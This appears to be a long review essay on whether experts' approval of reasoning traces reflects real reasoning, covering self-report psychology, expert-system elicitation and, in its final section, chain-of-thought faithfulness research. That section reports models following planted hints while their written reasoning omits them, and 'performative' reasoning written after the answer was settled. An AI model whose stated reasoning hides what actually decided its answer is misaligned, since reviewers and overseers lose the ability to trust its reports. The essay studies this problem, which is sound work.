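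Other researchers attribute much of the mismatch to how the weights are measured. John and Edwards cited many newer studies in which the weights people stated agreed well with those captured by regression. They wrote that Slovic and Lichtenstein's gloomy conclusions of 1971 were no longer justifiable, "if they ever were". Newell and Shanks note that researchers typically ask for the weights only once, sometimes after hundreds of judgements. In a study where novices rated their reliance on each cue after every prediction, the ratings and the captured weights were strongly correlated. Newell and Shanks also describe a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs because they usually occur together. When an experiment separates the two, the doctor relies sometimes on one and sometimes on the other, so the regression gives each only a moderate weight, although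 the doctor honestly calls both important.

Hoffman used "mental process" to mean only a function linking information to judgement, so the weights captured by regression don't reveal the steps by which a clinician reached a decision. A simple sum would also misdescribe how the physician handles the 78-year-old woman on steroids, because the absence of a stiff neck reassures the physician less in that patient than in others. Hoffman addressed this by adding terms in which cues multiply each other. A physician who recognises a resemblance to earlier patients may have no weights to report, in which case a poor answer to a question about weights is weak evidence about her self-knowledge.

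In one experiment, general practitioners did something close to endorsing an account of their own reasoning. They first decided whether to prescribe treatments such as cholesterol-lowering drugs for 130 invented patients, each described by 13 cues. Ten months later, as Newell and Shanks report, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts, each showing the weights inferred from one doctor's decisions, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they had decided. One of the 12 was their own. They included it 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance and an average of about 23% for each colleague's chart. The doctors had some ability to recognise their own reasoning, but just over half the time they picked three colleagues' charts instead.

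### When a verbal report is reliable

Ericsson and Simon explain both the failures and the successes by what a person was attending to. In their account, Nisbett and Wilson's participants went wrong because they were asked about information they had never attended to, so they had to infer an answer. People asked soon after a task about something they did attend to can often simply remember it.

Their arithmetic examples show which steps people can report. An adult who adds 3 and 4 retrieves 7 from memory and has no steps in between to report. Multiplying 17 by 45 takes longer and leaves intermediate results in short-term memory, such as the 315 from multiplying 45 by 7, which the person can say aloud. With practice, a process becomes automatic and its intermediate results stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert is faster than a novice but has less to report.

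Recognising meningitis within seconds is like adding 3 and 4, in that the physician can report that the diagnosis came to mind, but not how. Working out whether the cause is bacterial or viral is more like long multiplication, and she may well be able to say which possibilities she considered and which she dropped. Her reports should therefore be better evidence of her intermediate conclusions than of how much each finding contributed to them.

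How strongly a person's report counts as evidence also depends on how the researcher asks for it. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of learning that someone solved a problem by first aiming at a subgoal, X. The person may say yes when asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?", name X when asked whether they used any subgoals, or mention X unprompted while describing what they did. The unprompted mention is the strongest evidence and the yes is the weakest, because a person could easily say yes without remembering anything about the solution.

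Thinking aloud avoids many of these problems, but only if talking doesn't change the thinking. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke as they worked with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud took longer, but its effect on performance was indistinguishable from zero (*r* = −0.03). People told to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than people who worked in silence, so explaining had altered what they did.

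The meta-analysis supports thinking aloud as a method, but the reports still omit whatever never reached the person's attention. It also implies that the reasoning a physician explains to a student differs from how she reasons alone in more than speed.

### What kind of report an endorsement is

A physician who endorses a trace, unlike someone thinking aloud, may never have worked on the case, and she isn't recalling a particular decision. Ericsson and Simon were especially wary of asking people what they would do in a hypothetical situation or how they generally do something, because the answers may have little connection to anything those people had attended to.

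Reading the trace also prompts her. When she approves a trace that mentions the fever, the stiff neck, the rapid onset and the drowsiness, she in effect says she would have used all four. She might have mentioned only two if she had described the case before reading it. It would be better to compare the trace with a recording of her thinking aloud about the same patient than to rely on her opinion of the trace.

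People can recognize things about their own reasoning that they fail to volunteer, as the general practitioners showed. But the researchers could use the 130 decisions those doctors had made to work out which chart was theirs, and the doctors had to choose among charts. The physician sees only one trace, so we can't tell from her remark whether she would have been equally happy with a colleague's reasoning or a textbook's.

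In this respect she resembles the observers in the job-applicant study, who knew what would plausibly affect a judgement without having made it. But unlike them, she has treated such patients, and may remember deliberating over whether to wait for test results before giving antibiotics. If the trace includes that deliberation, her approval of that step carries some weight. Her approval is much weaker evidence that the stiff neck mattered more than the drowsiness, or that she would have thought of meningitis first.

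Researchers could check her remark by adapting Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. They would show several traces to doctors who have never worked with her and ask which ones she would call her own way of thinking. If the doctors can predict her answers, she is probably relying on what doctors in general believe about good reasoning, and her endorsement reveals little about her own reasoning.

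## Drawing reasoning out of experts: what the builders of expert systems learned

Psychologists mostly studied self-knowledge in short experiments. The builders of expert systems often worked with the same specialists for much longer, and they could test what a specialist told them by turning it into a program and checking its advice. They found that rules taken from experts could produce good advice and still leave out much of how the experts reasoned.

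### How knowledge engineers worked

Knowledge acquisition is the work of getting knowledge from experts into a form a program can use. Gaines and Shaw describe the basic routine in *Eliciting Knowledge and Transferring it Effectively to a Knowledge-Based System*. A knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, wrote the answers as rules, ran the rules on cases, and corrected them with the expert until the program performed acceptably.

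Suppose the infectious-disease physician tells an engineer that fever and a stiff neck suggest meningitis. The engineer writes this as a rule and runs it on old cases, and the program diagnoses meningitis in a man with influenza who had slept badly and couldn't turn his head. The physician explains that the test is whether he can bend his neck forward. She has checked this for years but hadn't thought to mention it. The engineer changes the rule and tries the next case.

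Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who promoted the term "knowledge engineering", called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in building expert systems. He believed that a program's performance depended mainly on how much specialist knowledge it had, and that experts were unable, rather than unwilling, to say much of what they knew. According to a 1983 description of the job quoted by Gaines and Shaw, the engineer knew far less about the subject than the expert did, and the words an expert uses with a novice are often inadequate for solving problems. The engineer and the expert had to work out a better vocabulary together, so the finished rules were partly the engineer's work.

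### What MYCIN's rules left out

The Stanford team that built MYCIN wrote its rules with physicians, and the program did well in formal evaluations, including a blinded one. Its rules therefore looked like good teaching material. William Clancey, who had joined the project in 1975, built GUIDON, a tutoring program that took medical students through cases and compared their answers with MYCIN's rules.

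In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (1986), Clancey recounts an exchange that convinced him something was missing. A student suggested that the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* might be causing an infection and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this, even though MYCIN had a rule linking *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55.

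MYCIN would apply that rule only after it had considered whether the patient had an infection, whether the infection was meningitis and whether the meningitis was bacterial. The student had skipped ahead, as a physician might. GUIDON also had no information about why the rule mentioned age. Another rule linked a different bacterium to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic, but its age condition served only to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. The people who wrote the rules knew which age condition was evidence and which wasn't, but the program stored both in the same form.

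No physician had chosen the order of MYCIN's questions either. The program tried its rules in the order the team had entered them. In one consultation, it asked about alcoholism, then about three unrelated matters, and then whether the patient had lost his spleen, although alcoholism and a missing spleen both pointed to the same bacterium.

The rule that puzzled Clancey first was a simple one: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline. (Some versions put the age at 7.) Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, supplies the missing steps:

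tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds to growing bones → discoloured teeth → an undesirable change in the body → don't prescribe it.

He came to separate the rule itself from three other kinds of knowledge, none of which MYCIN contained.

| Kind of knowledge | In the tetracycline case |
|---|---|
| Rule | Don't give tetracycline to a child under 8 |
| Structure | Age belongs with pregnancy and other facts about a patient that can rule out a drug |
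| Strategy | Consider such facts when choosing a treatment, not on first hearing the child's age |
| Support | The drug discolours growing teeth |

The reason behind a rule matters most in unusual cases. If tetracycline is the only drug available and a child may die without it, a physician who knows the reason for the rule against giving it to children can break that rule. MYCIN's rule did not include the reason, so the program could not weigh it against the child's life.

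When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not describing steps they had consciously taken. Clancey's explanation is that the missing steps are the same for every patient, so physicians don't need to repeat them. A lecturer who tells students about teeth and bones gives them a true and memorable reason for the rule, but she doesn't go through that reason when she prescribes.

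A teaching explanation can be useful even if it is false. Teachers had long told medical students to think of "bacteria eating glucose" to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. According to Clancey, biological research had discredited this explanation, but it still worked as a memory aid. A physician could recognise the same explanation in a language model's trace without ever having used it to diagnose anyone.

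### Rebuilding the program from studies of diagnosis

Clancey and Reed Letsinger responded by building a new program, NEOMYCIN. Researchers had recorded experts' reasoning on the same cases as MYCIN, and the records showed that the program didn't organise or use its knowledge as the experts did. MYCIN used the same data as a physician and some of the same intermediate concepts, but Clancey and Letsinger (1981) wrote in *NEOMYCIN* that its "weakly focused, exhaustive search is quite dissimilar from how people reason". This didn't surprise them, since nobody had designed MYCIN to simulate human reasoning.

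MYCIN also began too late in the diagnosis. It interpreted laboratory results for patients whose doctors already suspected meningitis, so it could never have suggested the illness in the 24-year-old man. Psychological studies of medical problem solving had found that physicians let early findings suggest a diagnosis, ask follow-up questions and keep a changing list of possibilities. Clancey and Letsinger built these habits into NEOMYCIN. One rule made the program consider meningitis when a patient had a stiff neck and a headache. If a user mentioned only the stiff neck, the program would ask about the headache, as a physician might. It could then consider broader alternatives, such as injury or cancer, before narrowing the diagnosis to a particular cause.

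In a sample case, NEOMYCIN considered meningitis as a possible diagnosis because a four-year-old boy had double vision. It then requested the number of days he had had abnormal neurological signs. The answer, 13, counted as weak evidence for chronic rather than acute meningitis. NEOMYCIN could change its line of questioning in response to new information, whereas MYCIN requested information only to complete a rule it was already applying.

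The program also drew on Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. Clancey and Letsinger taped his interviews and classes. Beckett told students to ask general questions early, and not to leave out "the important things on top" before narrowing down to infections. This advice contains hardly any medical knowledge, so it was well suited to a program that stored its strategy separately from its medical facts.

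They are also what a teacher would say. Clancey was encouraged that Beckett's best student followed the procedure Beckett had described in class. This shows that a person can diagnose patients that way, but not that Beckett did so when alone with a patient. Clancey wrote that he was not claiming that people reason through such general statements every time, or even realise that the patterns exist. He later tested NEOMYCIN as a model of diagnosis, which is a better way to find out than asking whether its strategy sounds right.

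By 1993 he no longer believed that MYCIN's rules were knowledge taken from experts' heads. In 1975 he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought an accurate label would have called them the team's representations of what three named doctors knew.

### The paradox of expertise

In 1983, the psychologist Paul Johnson called this difficulty the paradox of expertise. In an article on what kind of expert a system should be, he argued that the knowledge people most want to teach or put into a program is often what experts are least able to talk about. Ericsson and Simon's account of how practice makes steps automatic would explain why.

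Johnson described a colleague at a medical school who taught students how to diagnose. Johnson watched him with patients and saw that he didn't use the methods he taught. When Johnson eventually confronted him, the physician replied that he already knew this. He said he didn't know how he made a diagnosis but needed something to teach, so he made up plausible methods and hoped his students would turn them into effective ones.

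This single anecdote can't show how common such physicians are. But it does show that "how I reason" can mean either the process that produces an expert's decisions or an account the expert has reconstructed for a student to learn from, a colleague to check or a patient to understand. The reconstructed account can be better for those purposes because it is orderly, gives reasons and omits the false starts.

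Clancey's study of MYCIN suggests when physicians use reasoned accounts in diagnosis. He wrote that general principles about how disease works are good for summarising an argument, but "they don't drive the process of medical reasoning". Physicians fall back on them when they can no longer make sense of a problem, when a symptom is very unusual or when they want to justify a diagnosis they have already reached. The physician who recognises meningitis within seconds and compares bacteria with viruses afterwards fits this description.

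### Stated rules and learned rules

If experts can't fully state the rules they use, a program might do better by learning from cases they have diagnosed. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared the two approaches on 15 diseases of soybean plants. One set of rules came from a plant pathologist, and a learning program derived the other from 290 plants whose diseases were known. They tested both sets on 340 other plants. The learned rules ranked the correct disease first for about 98% of them, compared with about 72% for the pathologist's rules.

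The large gap is between two sets of rules, so it doesn't show how closely the pathologist's rules matched his own reasoning. If he could diagnose nearly all the plants himself, his rules left out much of his skill, but if he would have missed as many as his rules did, they might have described his reasoning well. Some of the gap may also come from how the rules were recorded, since a researcher who re-examined the data in 1992 reported problems with two of the rules.

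Asking an expert for rules can also be more efficient than learning them from cases. Gaines and Shaw give the example of choosing between hard contact lenses, soft lenses and none, which depends on the patient's age group, long or short sight, astigmatism and tear production. With three age groups and two values for each of the other facts, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of patient. An expert can convey the whole method in five rules or 14 well-chosen cases. A learning program given random cases needs about 90 on average, and about 1,970 if one irrelevant fact is added and 10% of the decisions are wrong.

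The contact-lens example also includes a case of weak equivalence. Gaines and Shaw show two sets of nine rules that give the same recommendation for all 24 kinds of patient. Every rule in one set depends on tear production, which requires a slow and expensive test to measure, but three rules in the other set don't use tear production. An optician who checked only the recommendations could approve both sets, although they require different information from some patients.

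### Comparing ways of questioning experts

Researchers at Nottingham University and their partners tested whether some ways of questioning experts worked better than others. Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, compared four:

- a structured interview;
- protocol analysis, in which the expert thinks aloud while solving problems and the engineer extracts rules from the transcript;
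- a card sort, in which the expert puts named items into groups and explains the grouping;
- a laddered grid, in which the engineer's questions lead the expert up and down a hierarchy of concepts.

They used eight experts in each of two subjects, stone tools and pottery. Protocol analysis, which was in common use, was the least efficient.

This need not contradict the psychological evidence in favour of thinking aloud, because the researchers were measuring something else. They counted the conditions in the resulting rules and divided by the minutes spent on the session and on turning its results into rules. If a card sort yields 60 conditions in an hour, it scores 1 per minute. If thinking aloud yields 80 but takes three hours and 20 minutes, mostly for working through the transcript, it scores 0.4. *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt,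 O'Hara and Crow, 1999) notes that thinking aloud eventually captured a large amount of knowledge, some of it hard to get any other way. It also points out that counting rules doesn't show whether they amount to a model of how the expert thinks.

Coverage was a problem with every method. In an earlier experiment that Shadbolt and colleagues describe, 32 geology students identified igneous rocks. The knowledge gathered from any one student covered only around 30% of the subject, although the students as a group covered it well. The students could do the task, since those who thought aloud made very few misidentifications, but the sessions didn't bring out much of the decision making behind their answers. The researchers could calculate the 30% only because the students' teachers could supply a complete standard to compare with, which usually doesn't exist for real experts.

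Burton and colleagues also used the same kind of questioning on people who knew nothing about a subject. These people produced plausible sets of rules from common sense alone. Like the observers in the job-applicant experiment, they could tell what would sound right without special knowledge.

One experiment came close to asking for an endorsement. In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987) drew rules about lighting for industrial inspection from an expert using an interview, a card sort and "twenty questions", in which the engineers inferred rules from the information she asked for. They then mailed her the rules and asked whether she agreed, disagreed or wanted changes. The proportion she approved didn't clearly differ between the methods. We can't tell from her approval whether all three methods described her knowledge equally well, or whether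 rules inferred from what she did and rules taken from what she said both merely looked right on paper.

### What experts leave out of a procedure

Experts can leave out steps that they are able to describe. In 2012, Richard Clark and colleagues reported a study of ten trauma surgeons who described how to insert an emergency shunt into the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, and five used instruments and visual aids. The researchers interviewed the tenth using cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer takes an expert through a task repeatedly and asks about each action and decision. Compared with a description produced by this method, the other surgeons' descriptions left out nearly 70% of the decisions that the procedure required.

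Learnlets' *experts and explanations* (2022), a blog post about learning, describes research at the University of Southern California as finding that experts can't access about 70% of what they do. The shunt study doesn't support so strong a claim. A surgeon supplied the missing decisions once an interviewer asked the right questions, so at least that surgeon had access to them. The standard also came largely from one person and from the method the study favoured. Another surgeon might perform the operation equally well with somewhat different decisions.

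The omissions probably matter to students. MindEdge, an online-learning company, describes an experiment in which surgical residents whose lessons were based on a cognitive task analysis of expert surgeons learned more than residents who had traditional lessons from the same surgeons. The surgeons evidently left out some of what they knew when no one prompted them.

Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and that no one had succeeded using only published descriptions. Collins concluded that the successful scientists had picked up tacit knowledge, including details whose importance the original builders had not noticed.

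Collins later studied the opposite case, in which a person can talk like an expert but can't do the work. He was not a physicist, but he had spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist each wrote answers to questions about the subject, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell them apart. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins as the physicist. He and Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise, and people acquire it by spending time talking with specialists. A language model may acquire something similar from what specialists have written.

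### Where elicitation succeeded

In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff found it "something of a mystery" that experts had a reputation for being inarticulate. His company, Expertech, had worked with some 2,000 sets of rules, and in his experience a confident expert in familiar surroundings would exhaust any engineer. Expertech once had 18 general practitioners spend a weekend writing rules for diagnosing four routine conditions, and they agreed on drafts, though these were far from complete.

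His evidence is mostly anecdotal, as he admits, and he was selling software for the purpose, but the systems he lists were in use. A Finnish bank had about 3,000 rules for deciding on loans to farmers. An insurance company's program helped its agents comply with financial regulations at 400 sites. Many of the others dealt with pensions, dismissal from work or the packaging of toxic materials. In such jobs, much of the method is already written down, and people have to be able to justify their decisions by it. An expert who explains how a regulation applies may well be describing the steps she takes.

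Experts departed from written rules, even legal ones. The law simplified the formalities for estates worth less than £5,000, but D'Agapeyeff says an expert at a bank might treat an estate of £5,200 the same way. His engineers learned such things by prompting experts at work on cases. When a trial run produced an error, an expert could respond by stating, without apparent thought, a rule involving factors the engineer had never heard of. Asking experts to describe their method would have produced much less.

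So D'Agapeyeff's success contradicts Johnson's paradox less than it first seems to. He thought that general practitioners reach a diagnosis quickly and then check that it fits the symptoms, and that they might at first be reluctant to admit this. He also wrote that people readily acknowledge that writing up decisions as a neat series of logical steps, as is usually done, is "a courtesy unconnected with reality".

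### What a reviewer may be agreeing with

A language model's trace usually looks like such a write-up. Suppose that in its trace for the 78-year-old woman, the model writes that she takes steroids, that steroids weaken the body's defences, and that bacteria which normally live in the body, such as *E. coli*, are therefore more likely to have caused her meningitis. The physician agrees with all of it. MYCIN had a rule that went directly from steroids to *E. coli* and two other bacteria, without the reason. The physician may make the same jump when she treats patients, and recall the reason only when a student asks. In that case, her approval of the middle step shows that she thinks it is medically correct, but not that she uses it in her own reasoning.

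Clancey's distinctions help show which parts of her approval to trust. If she says that she too would connect steroids with *E. coli*, she is reporting a rule, and her treatment of past patients could confirm that she follows it. Her approval of the reason for the rule is weaker evidence of how she reasons, because physicians often follow rules they can't justify. Her approval of the strategy is also weak evidence if the trace starts with broad possibilities and narrows them, since Beckett taught his students to do that.

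An expert's endorsement deserves more weight when the task has a written method that specialists follow in practice. If a model adjusts an antibiotic dose by looking up the patient's kidney function in a hospital table, and a doctor says she does the same, she is probably right. There is no such table for recognising an illness from a patient's appearance, so if she gives an orderly account of how she does it, the account is more likely to reflect how the skill is taught.

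Johnson's physician knew that he didn't use the methods he taught, and he said so when asked. Someone running a review of an AI's reasoning can similarly ask the reviewing physician to mark which steps in the trace she would take with a patient and which she would only explain to a student. Her answers would still be self-reports, with all their faults, but they would separate the two meanings that "that is how I would think about it" can have.

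## Checking whether a written chain of thought reflects the model's computation

When a physician marks the steps she would really take, she is judging only the text. The third assumption behind her remark is that the model took those steps, and she can't check that by reading. Many researchers don't try to check it either. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 16 of 42 recent medical AI papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way of interpreting the model.

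The available tests resemble the ones psychologists gave to shoppers, with the model's written chain of thought taking the place of the shopper's stated reasons. Researchers can also edit a model's reasoning halfway through or read the numbers it computes as it writes, neither of which is possible with a shopper.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model diagnoses bacterial meningitis in the case of the 24-year-old man, but diagnoses migraine when a tester adds a sentence saying that a senior neurologist suspects it. The added sentence very probably caused the change. If the trace discusses the headache but never mentions the neurologist, it leaves out what decided the answer.

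Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 by putting biasing features into prompts. Models rarely mentioned the features, even when the features changed the answer. A critical essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that this result ruled out a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the chain of thought.

Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on newer models trained to reason at length. According to Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, they reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints only 39% of the time.

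The same thing happens with medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, then repeated the questions with an added line stating that one option was correct. When the line named the right option, each model chose it at least 99% of the time. The table shows the results when the line named a wrong option.

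| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option the hint named | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

A model could reasonably treat such a line as information from the examiner, so following it isn't necessarily a fault. But in most of these explanations, a physician would have seen medical reasons for the wrong answer and no sign of the line that produced it. Claude was more open about the hints but no less likely to follow a bad one.

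Testers can also change facts that, unlike planted hints, would appear in real case notes. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) did this with licensing-exam questions. On one question, the patient's mental status on arrival affected a Claude model's answers more than any other factor, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. For the young man, the equivalent would be a trace that cites his fever and stiff neck when his drowsiness decided the diagnosis. The physician would have nothing to object to, because everything in the trace would be true.

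### Deciding whether a trace acknowledges a hint

The percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. Young collected 10,276 traces from 12 models, all from cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer, and used three automatic classifiers to check whether each trace acknowledged the hint. The first searched for 38 word patterns and scored 74.4% of the traces as faithful. The second added a panel of three language models for cases that the patterns missed, and scored 82.6% as faithful. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 alone to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and scored 69.7% as faithful.

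The panel scored DeepSeek-R1 at 94.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored it at 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39%. Young warns that the 39% came from different prompts and a different version of the model, so the scoring can't account for the whole range. But the 20-point gap between the panel and Claude Sonnet 4 comes from the scoring alone. The choice of classifier can also reverse comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4.

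The gap between the panel's score and Claude Sonnet 4's was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. The panel counted 97.3% of those traces as faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. Only the panel counted 883 of them as faithful, and only Claude Sonnet 4 counted another two. For example, a model might write that the neurologist suspects migraine, say it will consider the case independently, and then find reasons for migraine. Its trace mentions the hint but doesn't present it as a reason. The stricter standard is the right one for someone who wants to know why the model chose migraine, though it is also harder for the judge to apply.

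### Cutting and replacing the text

Researchers can also alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues set out the main versions of this test in 2023. They cut the chain short and made the model answer at once, inserted mistakes into it, or replaced it with dots. If the answer never changes, the model didn't need what the chain contained. A changed answer means the text had some influence, but, as in the whiteboard analogy, text can influence an answer without describing how the model reached it.

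In a variation, Afolabi and colleagues had each model list up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. They then blacked out those words, one step at a time, and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

A good physician might also produce a figure that looks this bad. If the case omitted the young man's stiff neck, she could still suspect meningitis from his fever, headache and drowsiness. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same objection: removing one step at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that other information duplicates. The test also altered the question but not the trace, so it measures whether the model needed the findings it cited, not the sentences it wrote.

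Afolabi and colleagues also found that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which they took as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models initially got only 8 to 14 questions wrong, and the difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT. A model that picks its words partly at random will also correct some of its mistakes on a second attempt, even with nothing blacked out.

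### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think the hint test has made chains of thought look worse than they are. A short text can't record everything that happens in a large network, so a trace that omits a hint may just be incomplete. In their own experiments on three small models, at least 80% of traces failed the hint test. But replacing the failed traces with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so the models had evidently used those traces for something.

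They then separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it reads question *x* followed by chain *c*. Adding the hint turns the question into *x*ₕ, and the chain that the model writes after seeing it is *c*ₕ. Then

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

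Suppose the model gives migraine a probability of 0.05 when it reads the original case and its original chain. Adding the neurologist's opinion but keeping the original chain raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.25. Leaving the opinion out but supplying the chain the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.55. Most of the opinion's influence here passes through the chain, even if the chain never mentions a neurologist.

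When Zaman and Srivastava used a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, they found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions. That is good evidence against the view that models settle on an answer first and then write a chain that has no effect on it. It is less reassuring for the physician. In the migraine example, the chain pushes the model towards migraine by giving medical reasons, but the model produced those reasons because a neurologist had suggested the diagnosis. She would be endorsing an argument that did affect the answer without seeing why the model argued for migraine, and "incomplete" seems too mild a word for a chain that leaves this out.

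Their other argument uses repeated sampling. If a trace omits a hint only for lack of room, they reason, some other trace for the same question should mention it. They generated 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where *n* is the number of traces that gave the hinted answer, *c* here is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C counts the ways of choosing *k* traces. With the professor hint, one model came close to 90% at *k* = 16, though the other two stayed below 50%.

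A score like that is possible even if most traces omit the hint. If each trace has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The physician reads only one trace, which would have a 90% chance of omitting the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if models mentioned hints at random, the score should have risen for every kind of hint as more traces were sampled, but it stayed nearly flat for hints hidden in metadata or formatting. It would also stay nearly flat if models mentioned those hints at random in one of every thousand traces.

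### Training on the wrong traces

Kaya Stechly and colleagues (2025) corrupted traces earlier, in the training data. They trained small networks from scratch to solve mazes, using traces of a standard search algorithm as worked examples. They trained other networks on traces unrelated to the mazes they accompanied. The networks trained on unrelated traces solved mazes about as well as the others, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

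So a trace can help a model reach right answers without meaning what it appears to mean. These networks learned one narrow task, and their traces were records of search operations, not English prose, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens when a large model writes about meningitis. But it does show that we can't conclude a model is following the sensible steps it writes just because it answers better after writing them.

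### Finding the steps that change the answer

All these methods disturb the model in some way. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step without editing the trace or adding a hint. They took the text up to just before a step, let the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. Then they did the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

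*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

Here *s* is the question and all the text so far, and *a* is the step. *V*(*s*) is the probability of reaching the answer from *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is that probability after adding *a* to *s*.

Their main example is a competition geometry problem in which two of the model's steps express doubt in nearly the same way. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This made no difference to its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, where it had in fact put a wrong sign. This step raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. With the researchers' usual 50 continuations from each point, that is the difference between 26 and 47 successes.

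Steps like the second one are rare. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident that it shifted the probability by more than 0.1, and fewer than 2% of steps in one of their main test sets met that definition. They asked several language models to find these steps by reading the traces. The best model beat chance, but its score was only between one-ninth and one-sixth of the noise ceiling, which is roughly the score the researchers' own measurements would get if repeated.

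Training a model specifically for the task helped, mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer, where it reached about half the ceiling. It reached only 10–20% on traces that ended in a right answer, which experts are most likely to endorse. The study covered mathematics and used language models of modest size as judges, so a physician reading about meningitis might do better, though she would still have only the text to judge from.

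A useful step can have a low advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Working out one part of it is necessary, but the model would have done that anyway, so writing it down doesn't change the odds of a correct answer. Similarly, if the model already has a 98% chance of diagnosing meningitis in the young man before it writes a word, no sentence in its trace, however sound, can raise that chance by more than two percentage points.

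A model's answer may often be settled before it writes out its reasoning. The right answer was more likely than not from start to finish in 24% of one small model's responses, and in 61% when its "thinking" mode was on. The improvement came mostly from problems that the model had in effect solved before it started to write. Hints in the prompt had a similar effect on a set of moral questions, reducing the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%.

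### Reading the answer before the text reaches it

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes each token. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from those numbers, such as the answer the model will eventually give. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on DeepSeek-R1 and on GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with downloadable parameters. At each point in a chain of thought, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when made to answer immediately, and with the prediction of a second language model that had read the text so far.

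The result depended on how hard the questions were. On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly require recall, the probe could predict the answer from near the start of the chain, long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three predictions began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1 this difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so the written chain can lag behind the model's computation even on hard questions.

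One easy question was what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. The researchers call this performative reasoning.

On a question about the programming language Python, however, the model was heading for an answer that would have been right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer had reached 90%. Then the model wrote about a difference in Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. High probe confidence therefore doesn't prove that a model has finished deciding. The written steps can still check a quick first answer, much as a physician might use her comparison of bacteria with viruses to check hers.

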